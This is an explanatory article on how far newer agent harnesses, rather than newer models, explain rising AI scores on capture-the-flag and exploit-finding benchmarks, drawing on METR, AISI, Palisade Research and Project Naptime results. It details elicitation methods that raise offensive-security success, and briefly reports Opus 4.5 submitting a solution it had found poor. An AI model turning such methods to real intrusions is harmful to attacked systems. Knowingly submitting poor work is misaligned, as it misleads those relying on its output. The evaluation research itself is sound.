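# Re-evaluating older language models with newer agent harnesses on security tasks

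## Models, harnesses and the question of what caused a higher score

An AI agent consists of a language model, called the underlying model, and software that lets it act, called the harness (or scaffold in many sources). The harness turns some of the model's text into commands, runs them and passes the results back. Developers and government institutes test agents on security tasks to learn how far AI could help someone break into computer systems, or help defenders find the weaknesses first. Scores on these tests have risen steeply since 2024, but models and harnesses both changed over that period, and each score depends on both. Researchers therefore run older models in newer harnesses and compare the results on the same tasks to find out how much each contributed to the rise.

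### What a harness contains

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, divides the harness into six parts. An observation interface turns raw output, such as a log or terminal text, into something the model can read. A context manager selects what to include in the prompt at each step and what to shorten or drop. A control loop sets the order of steps, the retries and the stopping point. An action interface converts the model's text into tool calls. A store keeps notes, files and the history of the run. A verification layer checks results, enforces permissions and budgets, and undoes failed steps.

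These parts change what the model reads and what happens to the text it writes, but not the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If the harness has dropped an early finding from the prompt by the time the model needs it, the model will probably fail the task however well it reasons. A harness that saves the finding to a file and puts it back into the prompt removes that cause of failure without retraining.

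Evaluators can also vary the parts one at a time. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-source models on security tasks. They added reasoning instructions to the prompt in some runs and removed the Python or command-line tools in others, then measured how each change affected the success rate.

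### An agent at work on a capture-the-flag task

Many of the tests are capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises that a player solves by finding a hidden string of text called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 of them from four competitions. The fastest human team took two minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest.

Their harness first gives the model a prompt with the goal and a list of starting files. The model replies in five fields: a reflection on the last result, a plan, a thought, a log of earlier steps, and one action. The harness runs the action in an isolated Linux environment and collects the output. On the next turn, the model sees only the original prompt and the last three exchanges. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches the limit of 15 turns. An evaluation program then compares the answer with the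 flag and awards one point if they match and zero if they don't.

The three remembered exchanges, the 15 turns, and the limits of 6,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per turn are all design choices (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researchers raised the output limit to 32,768 tokens for OpenAI's o1-preview because it often returned an empty reply at 2,000, and its score would then have depended more on the limit than on the model's ability.

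### Attempts, budgets and time horizons

Success rates also depend on how many attempts the agent gets. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of *k* attempts. If an agent has probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a 20% chance per attempt becomes about 49% over three. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of tasks with one attempt and 17.5% with the best of three, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% on both measures. Claude's five-point lead disappeared even though the models and tools stayed the same, so a pass@1 figure from one publication can't fairly be compared with a pass@3 figure from another.

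A token budget caps the text an agent may read and write on one attempt. Other evaluators cap turns, time or money. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a study of training security agents, replaced an earlier harness's limit of $3 per task with a limit of 40 turns, because the effect of a money limit depends on the model's price. With a large budget, a long run eventually exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once. Many harnesses then use context compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary so that the agent can continue.

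A time horizon expresses performance as a length of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sets out the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. With durations on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

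P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* the 50% horizon and *β* the steepness of the decline. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The 16 minutes measure a task's difficulty for a person, not the time the agent spends on it.

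METR chooses a harness for each model after trials on a small set of tasks, so its trend reflects changes in both the model and the harness. AISI keeps a simple harness and a low token cap so that results stay comparable over time, and accepts that this understates what the newest models can do. Its trend comes closer to isolating the model's contribution, but only under those restrictions. Both organisations are also running short of difficult tasks. METR marks its horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. In the full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

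### A trend that mixes models with harnesses

Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models on security tasks, published a much steeper trend on December 10, 2025. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* plots success rates on private challenges in three difficulty tiers. In the hard tier, the leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn.

Each tier has a fixed set of tasks, so easier tasks cannot explain the rise, and because the tasks are private, models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. But the harness changed. Each point averages the most capable models of its date, and Irregular notes that the points "reflect different model generations and scaffolding setups". It attributes the jump to better reasoning, better-curated training data and changes in harness and tools, but does not say how much each contributed. The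 curve is good evidence that the best agents of late 2025 solved much harder tasks than the best agents of a year earlier, but it does not show how the older models would have done in the late-2025 harness.

The same post shows Cybench scores rising from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. This trend, too, combines several changes. Many of the figures come from system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model, and some cover only a subset of the problems.

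### The crossed comparison

A crossed comparison runs every model in every harness on the same tasks. The smallest version has two models and two harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asks evaluators to hold constant the task order, the execution environment, the scoring script, the model's settings and the stopping rules. The figures below are invented.

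| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| **New model** | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| **Gain from the new model** | 20 points | 35 points | 60 points from both changes |

A publication that reported only the old agent and the new one would show a rise from 20% to 80%. The full table shows that the new harness adds 25 points to the old model and 40 to the new one. The difference, 15 points, is the interaction: the amount by which the harness helps one model more than it helps the other. It follows from all four cells:

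80 − 40 − 45 + 20 = 15.

Because of the interaction, the division of the 60 points depends on which change comes first. Changing the harness first credits it with 25 points and the model with the remaining 35. Changing the model first credits it with 20 points and the harness with 40. Averaging over the two orders gives the harness 32.5 points and the model 27.5. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who produced it. In a two-by-two table, it splits the 15-point interaction equally between the harness and the model, which is a convention and not a finding from the data.

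Which model gains more from the new harness also depends on whether the gain is measured in points or as a ratio. The new harness adds more points to the new model's score, but it multiplies the old model's score by 2.25 and the new model's by 2.

### The missing cell

Published work usually doesn't include the old model's score in the new harness, which is the 45% in the example. A tester with a new model and a new harness has little commercial reason to rerun the old model, and can quote its earlier score without any new testing.

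A tester who has every score except the old model's in the new harness knows the harness's effect on the new model (40 points) and the model's effect in the old harness (20 points), but not the interaction or the averaged shares. If the old model would have stayed at 20% in the new harness, the interaction is 40 points and the harness's averaged share is 20. If it would have reached 60%, the interaction is zero and the share is 40. The three known scores fit either case, so the tester can't use them to estimate what the old model can do in the new harness.

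Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, come closer than most to separating the effect of the model from that of the harness. They ran GPT-4-Turbo, by then an older model, in their new harness, CTFAgent, and compared the results with the baseline from an earlier framework, InterCode. Their results for the newer model, o1-preview, are incomplete because, to save money, they tested it only on the InterCode tasks that GPT-4-Turbo had failed. They also had to adapt the harness because o1-preview could not call tools in the usual way.

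*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that in every benchmark it reviews, the gap between a model alone and a model in an agent harness exceeds the gap between successive model generations. That claim is based on comparing results across separate publications, and it is about adding a harness, which is a much larger change than replacing an old one. Replacing a harness can make very little difference, as in *CyberGym* (2025), which tested GPT-4.1 on security tasks in two harnesses built for general coding and two built for capture-the-flag work and found similar success rates.

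Fuller grids of models and harnesses show how much a harness's effect can vary between models. On Cybench, a harness with a richer terminal session raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 17.5% to 20% and lowered GPT-4o from 17.5% to 10%, so its effect differed by 10 points between the two models. The size of that difference is uncertain because, with 40 tasks, it reflects only one more task solved by Claude and three fewer by GPT-4o. The position paper by Zhang and colleagues reports a larger grid on coding, with three models in three harnesses, 100 tasks and two runs per cell. Moving from the simplest harness to the fullest added 13 points to GLM-5.1's score and 8.5 points each to the scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6.

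In that grid, scores varied more across harnesses than across models, with average variances of 18.5 and 2.4. But the researchers had picked three models that were close together on a leaderboard, which kept the variance across models small. They restrict their thesis to models of comparable ability, so it does not apply to a comparison between a 2024 model and a 2026 one.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 coding tasks in its vendor's harness and in a neutral one, and found an overall difference of only 1.25 points. The vendor's harness scored 9 points lower on the 61 tasks drawn from code repositories and 23.7 points higher on the 19 contest tasks. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data.

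Harnesses may differ widely in token use even when their success rates are similar. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three harnesses with two models and found gaps of 0 to 8 points in success rate, but up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. Under a tight token budget, a difference that large could easily affect scores.

### Why the split matters for risk assessment

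Developers usually classify a model's risk when they release it. For instance, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity at launch under its risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. Harnesses keep improving after release, and people outside the company can build their own, so a released model can become more capable without retraining.

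The concern is partly about elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through prompts, tools, budgets or training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model could do with better elicitation. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* illustrates how large the gap could be with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment. Attackers also work on elicitation, and Irregular cites GTG-1002, an intrusion campaign whose operators put a frontier model into a purpose-built control layer, while people still chose the targets and checked the results.

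In the invented example, an assessor who credited the whole 60-point rise to the model would watch only new releases and miss that the old model, already in public use, had gone from 20% to 45%. One who credited it all to the harness would expect the old model to reach 80%, overestimating its score by 35 points and so overstating the danger from it. Testing the old model with the new harness, which gives the 45% score, corrects both mistakes. An assessor can also start from that score to express the harness gain as the extra training compute that would have produced it (the compute-equivalent gain) or as months of model progress.

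## METR's tests of GPT-4 in successive harnesses, and of later models in vendors' harnesses

In March 2024, METR published an early experiment that measured the effects of post-training and the harness separately. Post-training is the training a developer does after the first large training run, such as teaching a model to follow instructions. METR wanted to know how much safety margin an evaluator should add to a test result to allow for later improvements by the developer or by outsiders who stole the weights.

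### Four harnesses and three versions of GPT-4

METR built four harnesses, which roughly retrace a year of its own development work:

- **Basic** gives the model a short prompt and two tools, a command line and Python, and reads the model's actions from plain text.
- **Chat** uses OpenAI's chat format and its built-in syntax for calling tools.
- **All tools** adds tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and images, along with reworked prompts and fixes that make the agent more robust.
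- **All tools + RM** has the model propose eight actions at every step and runs the one that a reward model, a second model trained to judge actions, rates highest.

METR made the reward model by fine-tuning a copy of the agent's underlying model on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The fullest harness therefore includes a fine-tuned model, although the model that proposes the actions keeps its original weights.

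METR ran three versions of GPT-4 in the basic harness: the raw pretrained model, the March 2023 release and the June 2023 update. The differences between their scores measure the effect of OpenAI's post-training. METR then ran the June version in the other three harnesses to measure the effect of its own work. It left out GPT-4 Turbo because that model was probably built on a different pretrained model, so a higher score could have come from better pretraining.

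METR never ran the raw model in the fuller harnesses, so the GPT-4 results can't show whether a better harness would have made up for some of the missing post-training. It did run GPT-3.5 Turbo in all four harnesses, which allows a crossed comparison with the June version of GPT-4.

### Few of the tasks were security tasks

The test set had 195 tasks in 12 families, including small programming jobs, server repairs, estimation problems and difficult science questions. Only two were security tasks, both taken from Hack The Box, a security training platform, and rated "Very Easy". METR ran every task in the smaller families three times, so these two made up about 2% of the total score. Question answering and reasoning accounted for about 60%. The results are therefore very weak evidence about hacking ability, and the experiment is useful here mainly for its design.

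Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed. Success rates had levelled off by that point. METR did not tell the agents about the limit, so it could work out afterwards what they would have scored with a lower one. The reward-model agents used about twice as many tokens for the same number of steps, because the reward model also had to process everything. Under a tight token budget, the fullest harness would have completed only about half as many steps as the one before it.

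### A large gain from post-training and a small one from the harness

In the basic harness, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5±2% of tasks and the June 2023 version on 30±6%. The fullest harness raised the June version to 38±6%. METR puts the gain from post-training at 26 points and the gain from its harness work at 8, and the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

The error bars are 95% confidence intervals, which METR calculated by resampling the tasks. If the errors in the last two scores were independent, the interval for the harness gain would run from about −0.5 to 16.5 points. Both scores come from the same tasks, so a paired calculation would probably give a narrower range. The data are still consistent with no gain or with a gain well above 8 points.

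METR tentatively concluded that making an agent dramatically more capable is hard once its model has had competent post-training, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. The small gain in METR's tests contrasts with later work on the security benchmark InterCode-CTF, where researchers scored 95%.

METR also adapted two public agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain library. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic harness with the same model. If METR had started from either one, it would have measured a larger gain from its harness work.

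### The step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 as a unit

To judge whether 26 points was a lot, METR compared it with the gap in success rate between two generations of models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both run in the fullest harness. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 raised its success rate by about as much as that gap, and METR's harness work raised it by roughly a third of the gap.

METR warns that it may have overestimated the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. It developed its techniques mostly on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which might have scored higher with equal effort. If the step were smaller, the harness gain would be a larger fraction of it. With a step of 20 points, for example, the 8-point harness gain would be 0.4 of a step.

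The size of a generation, measured as the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, also depends on the harness. If a harness helps GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap widens, and the same improvement counts as a smaller fraction of a generation.

### Why the estimates could be too high or too low

METR selected tasks that it expected to separate the agents it was testing. For some task families, it first tried an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if the agent solved something in it. Choosing tasks this way may exaggerate the differences between agents about as capable as the GPT-4 Turbo agent. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. Better prompts could have raised its 5% score and reduced the measured gain from post-training.

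Other limitations could instead make the 8-point figure too low. METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which offered fewer methods than direct access to the weights would have. METR also did not try some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. Finally, the tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities, where easy improvements may have remained because OpenAI had probably put less work into them than into everyday tasks. This last limitation matters most for security, where the figure could be a serious underestimate.

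### Claude Code and Codex against METR's own harnesses

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had built programming harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, and optimised them for their own models. Some readers suspected that METR was underestimating what the models could do by testing them in general-purpose harnesses. In February 2026, METR published a direct test, in which it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe.

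ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before each action, several others propose actions, and further copies compare the proposals. Codex is also a simple loop, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code lets the main agent start additional agents to search code or plan. Both vendors' products use much longer prompts than METR's harnesses and tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

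METR compared the agents by their 50% time horizons. To estimate uncertainty, it used a bootstrap, which resamples the data at random many times and recalculates the result. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat METR's Triframe harness in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but is not statistically significant.

METR had already published a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the same updated set of tasks, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 on an earlier set. Single estimates like these are very imprecise, with confidence intervals that often extend by a factor of two in both directions, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Comparisons between agents are more reliable because much of the error is shared. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues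 (2025) explain that tasks that take people the same time can differ widely in difficulty for AI, so a suite with unusually hard tasks lowers every model's horizon.

An earlier test had shown a larger disadvantage for Codex. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and below an hour in Codex. METR could not run both harnesses on exactly the same tasks, so part of the difference may come from the tasks, and it treated the result as preliminary.

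### Possible reasons for the missing advantage

Too small a token budget could have lowered the scores in the vendors' harnesses. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 had 16 million. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off within its budget, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

The choice of model may matter more. Vendors can train a model inside a particular harness, but METR tested Codex with GPT-5, not the related GPT-5-Codex. METR thought GPT-5-Codex might do better in Codex but doubted that switching would more than double the horizon. It also described its adapted versions of Claude Code and Codex as "rough around the edges" and thought that extra prompting to discourage giving up early could bring moderate gains.

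METR's explanation is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check in on the work, whereas its tests leave the agent alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code discovered at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On this account, a harness can be better for everyday programming without being better on METR's tasks.

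The lack of an advantage surprised some critics. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, an April 2026 post, argued that much of the practical progress of 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart missed it. A correction was added after a reader pointed out the tests, but one of the post's authors still found the result hard to make sense of.

METR's preliminary results also suggest that the better harness depends on the model. Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. The February comparison therefore set each vendor's product against the METR harness that seemed to suit the model better. A comparison with the other METR harness might have favoured the vendors' products.

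METR's tests cover software tasks in general, including security, but METR reported no separate security result. The average could therefore hide a difference on security tasks, as the average in Arjmandi's coding results hid a difference between task types.

### How far METR's re-estimates moved earlier scores

METR recalculated the horizons of earlier models in January 2026, when it released version 1.1 of its time-horizon measurements. It had replaced Vivaria, its previous software for running evaluations, with a system called Inspect. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a short summary of the release, the horizon of Opus 4.5 rose about 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the first estimate. METR's announcement of that estimate, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*,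 gave a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The trend changed more. For the period since 2023, the time it takes the best models' horizon to double fell from 165 days to 131. This doubling time would have stayed the same if every model's horizon had risen by the same percentage, so the update probably affected some models more than others.

These changes do not measure the effect of the new software, because METR also changed the tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the release, notes that METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, counts 170 tasks in the first data release and 228 in the second, with only 155 in both. Comparing old and new runs on those 155 tasks would come closer to isolating the software's effect.

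Excluding even a few tasks can shift a horizon considerably. When METR excluded seven problematic tasks from its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimated horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, or about 28%. GPT-5's horizon rose by about the same percentage. The model and the harness stayed the same, yet the change was more than twice as large as the one for Opus 4.5 in January.

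In March 2026, METR changed its estimates again without rerunning any agents. METR explains that its statistical fit had penalized steep curves, which made every model's success rate appear to fall too gradually as tasks got longer. The penalty tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The January figure for Opus 4.5 predates this correction, and a 20% cut would lower it to 4 hours 16 minutes, below the original estimate.

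For the oldest models, even a large change in the horizon may reflect only a modest gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes on the 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a new harness multiplied GPT-4's horizon by ten and a recent model's by three, it would not necessarily have helped GPT-4 more.

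## Repeated tests on InterCode-CTF and CyberSecEval 2

METR's test set contained only two security tasks. InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of 100 capture-the-flag tasks, gives more direct evidence about hacking ability because several teams have rerun it with new agents. The best published score rose from 40% in 2023 to 95% in December 2024. Google's security researchers also reran another benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, and included two models from the original test.

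### GPT-4 in the original harness

Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues introduced InterCode-CTF in *Language Agents as Hackers* (2023). They took the tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high school students, and solved each one themselves to make sure it worked, which took 3.5 minutes on average and up to 15 minutes for the hard ones.

Their harness gave GPT-4 a short prompt and an isolated Linux system. The model had ten turns to submit the right flag, and on each turn it could run Bash or Python code and read the output. It solved 40 of the 100 tasks, including both web exploitation tasks and 20 of the 33 general skills tasks, but none of the four binary exploitation tasks, which involve attacking flaws in compiled programs.

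GPT-4 solved no tasks after its fourth turn. When its first approach failed, it tended to repeat its commands with small adjustments. Yang and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 and two open models, but these couldn't reliably write actions in a format the harness could read, so they have no scores. These models may have known more about security than the test could measure.

### Three later results

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models on 81 of the tasks, and they solved 24. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), a thesis that reviews this work, notes that the largest model, Gemini Ultra, only slightly outperformed the open-source Lemur-70B-Chat.

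EnIGMA, a harness built for capture-the-flag tasks, solved 72 of 100 in 2024. According to *Cyber-Zero*, it adds specialised security tools and interactive interfaces designed for language models. An agent can keep a debugger or a server connection open between turns, and it reads long files 100 lines at a time.

In December 2024, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the offensive capabilities of AI, reported that its agent solved 81 of the 85 tasks (95%).

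| Agent | Year | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original harness | 2023 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 2024 | 24 of 81 | 30% |
| EnIGMA | 2024 | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Palisade Research's agent | 2024 | 81 of 85 | 95% |

The number of tasks varies because some no longer work or don't suit a text-only agent. *Cyber-Zero* excludes nine because seven depend on competition servers, several of which have shut down, and two hide the flag in an image. Removing broken tasks makes a benchmark fairer, but a score on the remaining tasks isn't comparable with one on all 100. If the 15 tasks missing from the 2024 result counted as failures, its score would fall from 95% to 81%.

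### What changed in the 95% agent

Palisade Research calls its design ReAct&Plan and stresses that it needed no complex engineering. Several of its changes address weaknesses seen in the 2023 run. The agent sees all its previous commands and their results, and it has more than ten turns. It replies in a fixed structure, which reduces the formatting errors that kept weaker models out of the original test. Its Linux system has additional standard tools and Python packages.

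The other changes make the model reason in writing before each action and add a separate step for planning how to approach the task. The agent can also start again after a failure, and a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

The larger turn limit probably contributed little by itself. Palisade Research found that its agent finished most tasks in one or two turns, and GPT-4 had made no use of its last six turns in 2023. More turns would have helped mainly on the hardest tasks, when combined with the other changes.

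### Splitting the rise from 40% to 95%

The model, the set of tasks and the number of attempts all changed between the two results, so the 55-point rise can't be attributed to the harness alone. The intermediate results split the rise into five steps.

| Change | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count 85 tasks instead of 100 | 40% | 47% | +7 points |
| Replace GPT-4 with GPT-4o | 47% | 30% | −17 points |
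| Allow ten attempts instead of one | 30% | 51% | +21 points |
| Move GPT-4o to the new harness, with five attempts | 51% | 93% | +42 points |
| Use a second model for planning | 93% | 95% | +2 points |

The fourth step is the closest to a same-model comparison. GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks with ten attempts in the original design, and 79 with five attempts in the new design when it did both the planning and the acting. This 42-percentage-point difference probably understates the gain at an equal number of attempts, because the old design would likely have solved fewer tasks with five. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, since its 95% margin of error is roughly 12 points even if the two runs are treated as independent samples.

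Repeated attempts helped less than a simple calculation would predict. If GPT-4o had a 30% chance of solving each task, ten independent attempts would bring it to 97%. It reached 51%, so its successes were concentrated on some tasks, and it failed others on all ten attempts. With the new harness, the model solved tasks that it had not solved in ten attempts with the old design, so the harness must have done more than give it extra chances.

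GPT-4o, the newer model, scored 17 points below GPT-4 in the old harness with one attempt. Part of that gap could come from differences between test runs. GPT-4's 47% matches its original 40 solved tasks out of 85, so it may be the 2023 result recalculated rather than a new run. If the gap is real, the old harness suited GPT-4o poorly, and the model had more to gain than usual from a new one.

No run of GPT-4 in the ReAct&Plan harness appears to have been published, so its score there is unknown. Adding GPT-4o's 42-point gain to GPT-4's score would not give a reliable estimate, because the two models seem to have responded differently to the original design.

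Palisade Research attributes the low scores of earlier work to a lack of effective elicitation. The results support this strongly for GPT-4o, but it remains a plausible guess for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0, which produced two of the earlier scores. The gain is far larger than the 8 points METR measured, but METR started from a harness it had already adapted to the model.

### More attempts and better prompts with one fixed model

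Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied how far an attacker could improve an agent with a small computing budget and no outside help. They used an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family throughout. They removed ten unsolvable InterCode-CTF tasks and split the rest into 54 for development and 36 for testing. The agent solved 58% of the test tasks with one attempt of up to 20 turns at each.

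More attempts and more turns each improved the agent's results, with diminishing returns. Extra turns helped less when the agent got stuck repeating a command, the same failure that GPT-4 had shown in 2023. Iterative prompt refinement, in which the model reads the record of a failed attempt and writes an improved task prompt for the next one, worked better than plain repetition.

The best method raised performance by more than 40% relative to the baseline, within a budget of eight hours on one H100 graphics processor, which cost less than $36. That implies a score above about 81%. The two scores are again counted differently, because the baseline allows one attempt and the improved score counts a success in any of several. The test set is also small, so each task is worth almost 3 percentage points.

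Whether repeated attempts should count depends on the attack a test models. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to their own computer, from targets that change with each attempt, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures. A score based on many attempts is reasonable for a resettable target but overstates the chance of success where a failed attempt raises an alarm.

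They also let the model redesign its own workflow, including its reasoning steps, planning and tool use. The model proposed new workflows and received their scores on the development tasks. Some had higher single-attempt scores than the original, but scores varied a lot from one proposal to the next. This is strictly a harness gain, since neither the model's weights nor the number of attempts changed.

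### Training the model while the harness stays fixed

*Cyber-Zero* kept the harness fixed and changed the model instead. It used EnIGMA+, an updated version of EnIGMA, and trained models further on simulated solutions to capture-the-flag tasks. On 91 InterCode-CTF tasks with one attempt each, this training raised the success rate of the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 from 65.9% to 82.4%, and that of the 8-billion-parameter version from 41.8% to 64.8%.

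Even before this training, the smaller model roughly matched GPT-4's 2023 score. But it had up to 40 turns and a much richer set of tools, so the similar scores don't show that the two models were equally capable.

Some of the training gain may come from learning to use the harness, because the simulated solutions followed EnIGMA's format and the researchers tested the trained models in EnIGMA+. One 7-billion-parameter model, already trained for software engineering, scored zero at first because it failed to follow the harness's instructions. After the new training it scored 46.2%. The zero was a poor measure of what the model could do, and a different harness might also have fixed the problem that training fixed.

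Training also made the agents less repetitive. The 8-billion-parameter model repeated the same action three times in a row in 36% of its InterCode-CTF runs before training and in 11% afterwards. A harness can also reduce this repetition by showing the model the full history or including a planning step. A model that already avoids such loops would probably gain less from those features, which is one reason a harness's benefit could depend on the model.

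### Could the models have memorised the answers?

The tasks come from a public competition, and Yang and colleagues published their test suite with the benchmark, so models trained later may have seen the tasks, the flags or written solutions. This could bias any comparison between older and newer models. The short solutions in the 2024 re-test could reflect memorisation as well as easy tasks.

An evaluator can check for the crudest form of contamination by looking for runs in which the model submits a flag it has not found. Runs that pass this check could still be contaminated, because a model could remember the method from a published solution and then carry it out properly. *Cyber-Zero* excluded solutions from the benchmark's source competitions from its own training data, but that can't remove what the models had already learned.

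Memorisation is a weaker objection to the GPT-4o comparison, because the same model, with the same memory of its training data, ran in both harnesses. The new harness may still have made remembered methods easier to use, for example by supplying a tool that a published solution relies on. In that case, the 42-point gain would be real on these tasks but might not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

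*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Meta, generates many of its test programs at random to try to avoid memorisation. The model must find an input that exploits a flaw in the program. In the buffer overflow tests, the input must make the program write past the end of a block of memory and change a nearby value. Changing the value earns half a point, and setting it correctly earns a full point. Another group, which Google calls the advanced memory corruption tests, covers a wider range of memory errors and gives one point or none.

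None of the models did well. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. But the models worked under severe restrictions. Each received the whole source file and had to give a single answer in a fixed format, without writing out its reasoning or testing the answer.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought this format made the tasks unrealistically difficult. They re-tested the benchmark in June 2024 with a harness called Project Naptime. Its agent can browse the source code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. When the agent reports success, the harness automatically checks whether the input works. The harness runs up to 20 independent attempts of up to 16 steps each.

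In the headline results, scores rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows and from 24% to 76% on advanced memory corruption. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo were in both the original test and the re-test. Glazunov and Brand added Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, and left out the Mistral models because of technical problems.

They also reran the original prompt with 1, 10 and 20 attempts, so prompts can be compared at equal numbers of attempts. The table gives average scores as percentages. For memory corruption, it uses the revised tests described below.

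| Test and model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Buffer overflow** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 19 | 21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2 | 71 | 20 | 100 |
| **Memory corruption, revised** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22 | 19 | 32 | 39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26 | 32 | 32 | 55 |

On the buffer overflow tests with one attempt, Naptime added 69 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score and 3 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's, a difference of 66 points. More attempts with the original prompt could not have produced the same result, because each success with that prompt earned only half a point. Glazunov and Brand therefore expected scores with it to level off at around 50%.

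The weaker model's small gain has two possible explanations. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to use Naptime, since it must chain several tool calls without a mistake. The other possible explanation is that the prompt did not state that the program contained a flaw to exploit. When they added one sentence about this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 26% to 72% with 20 attempts. They expected a similar improvement for GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not report testing it. Part of the 66-point interaction may therefore come from an unclear prompt.

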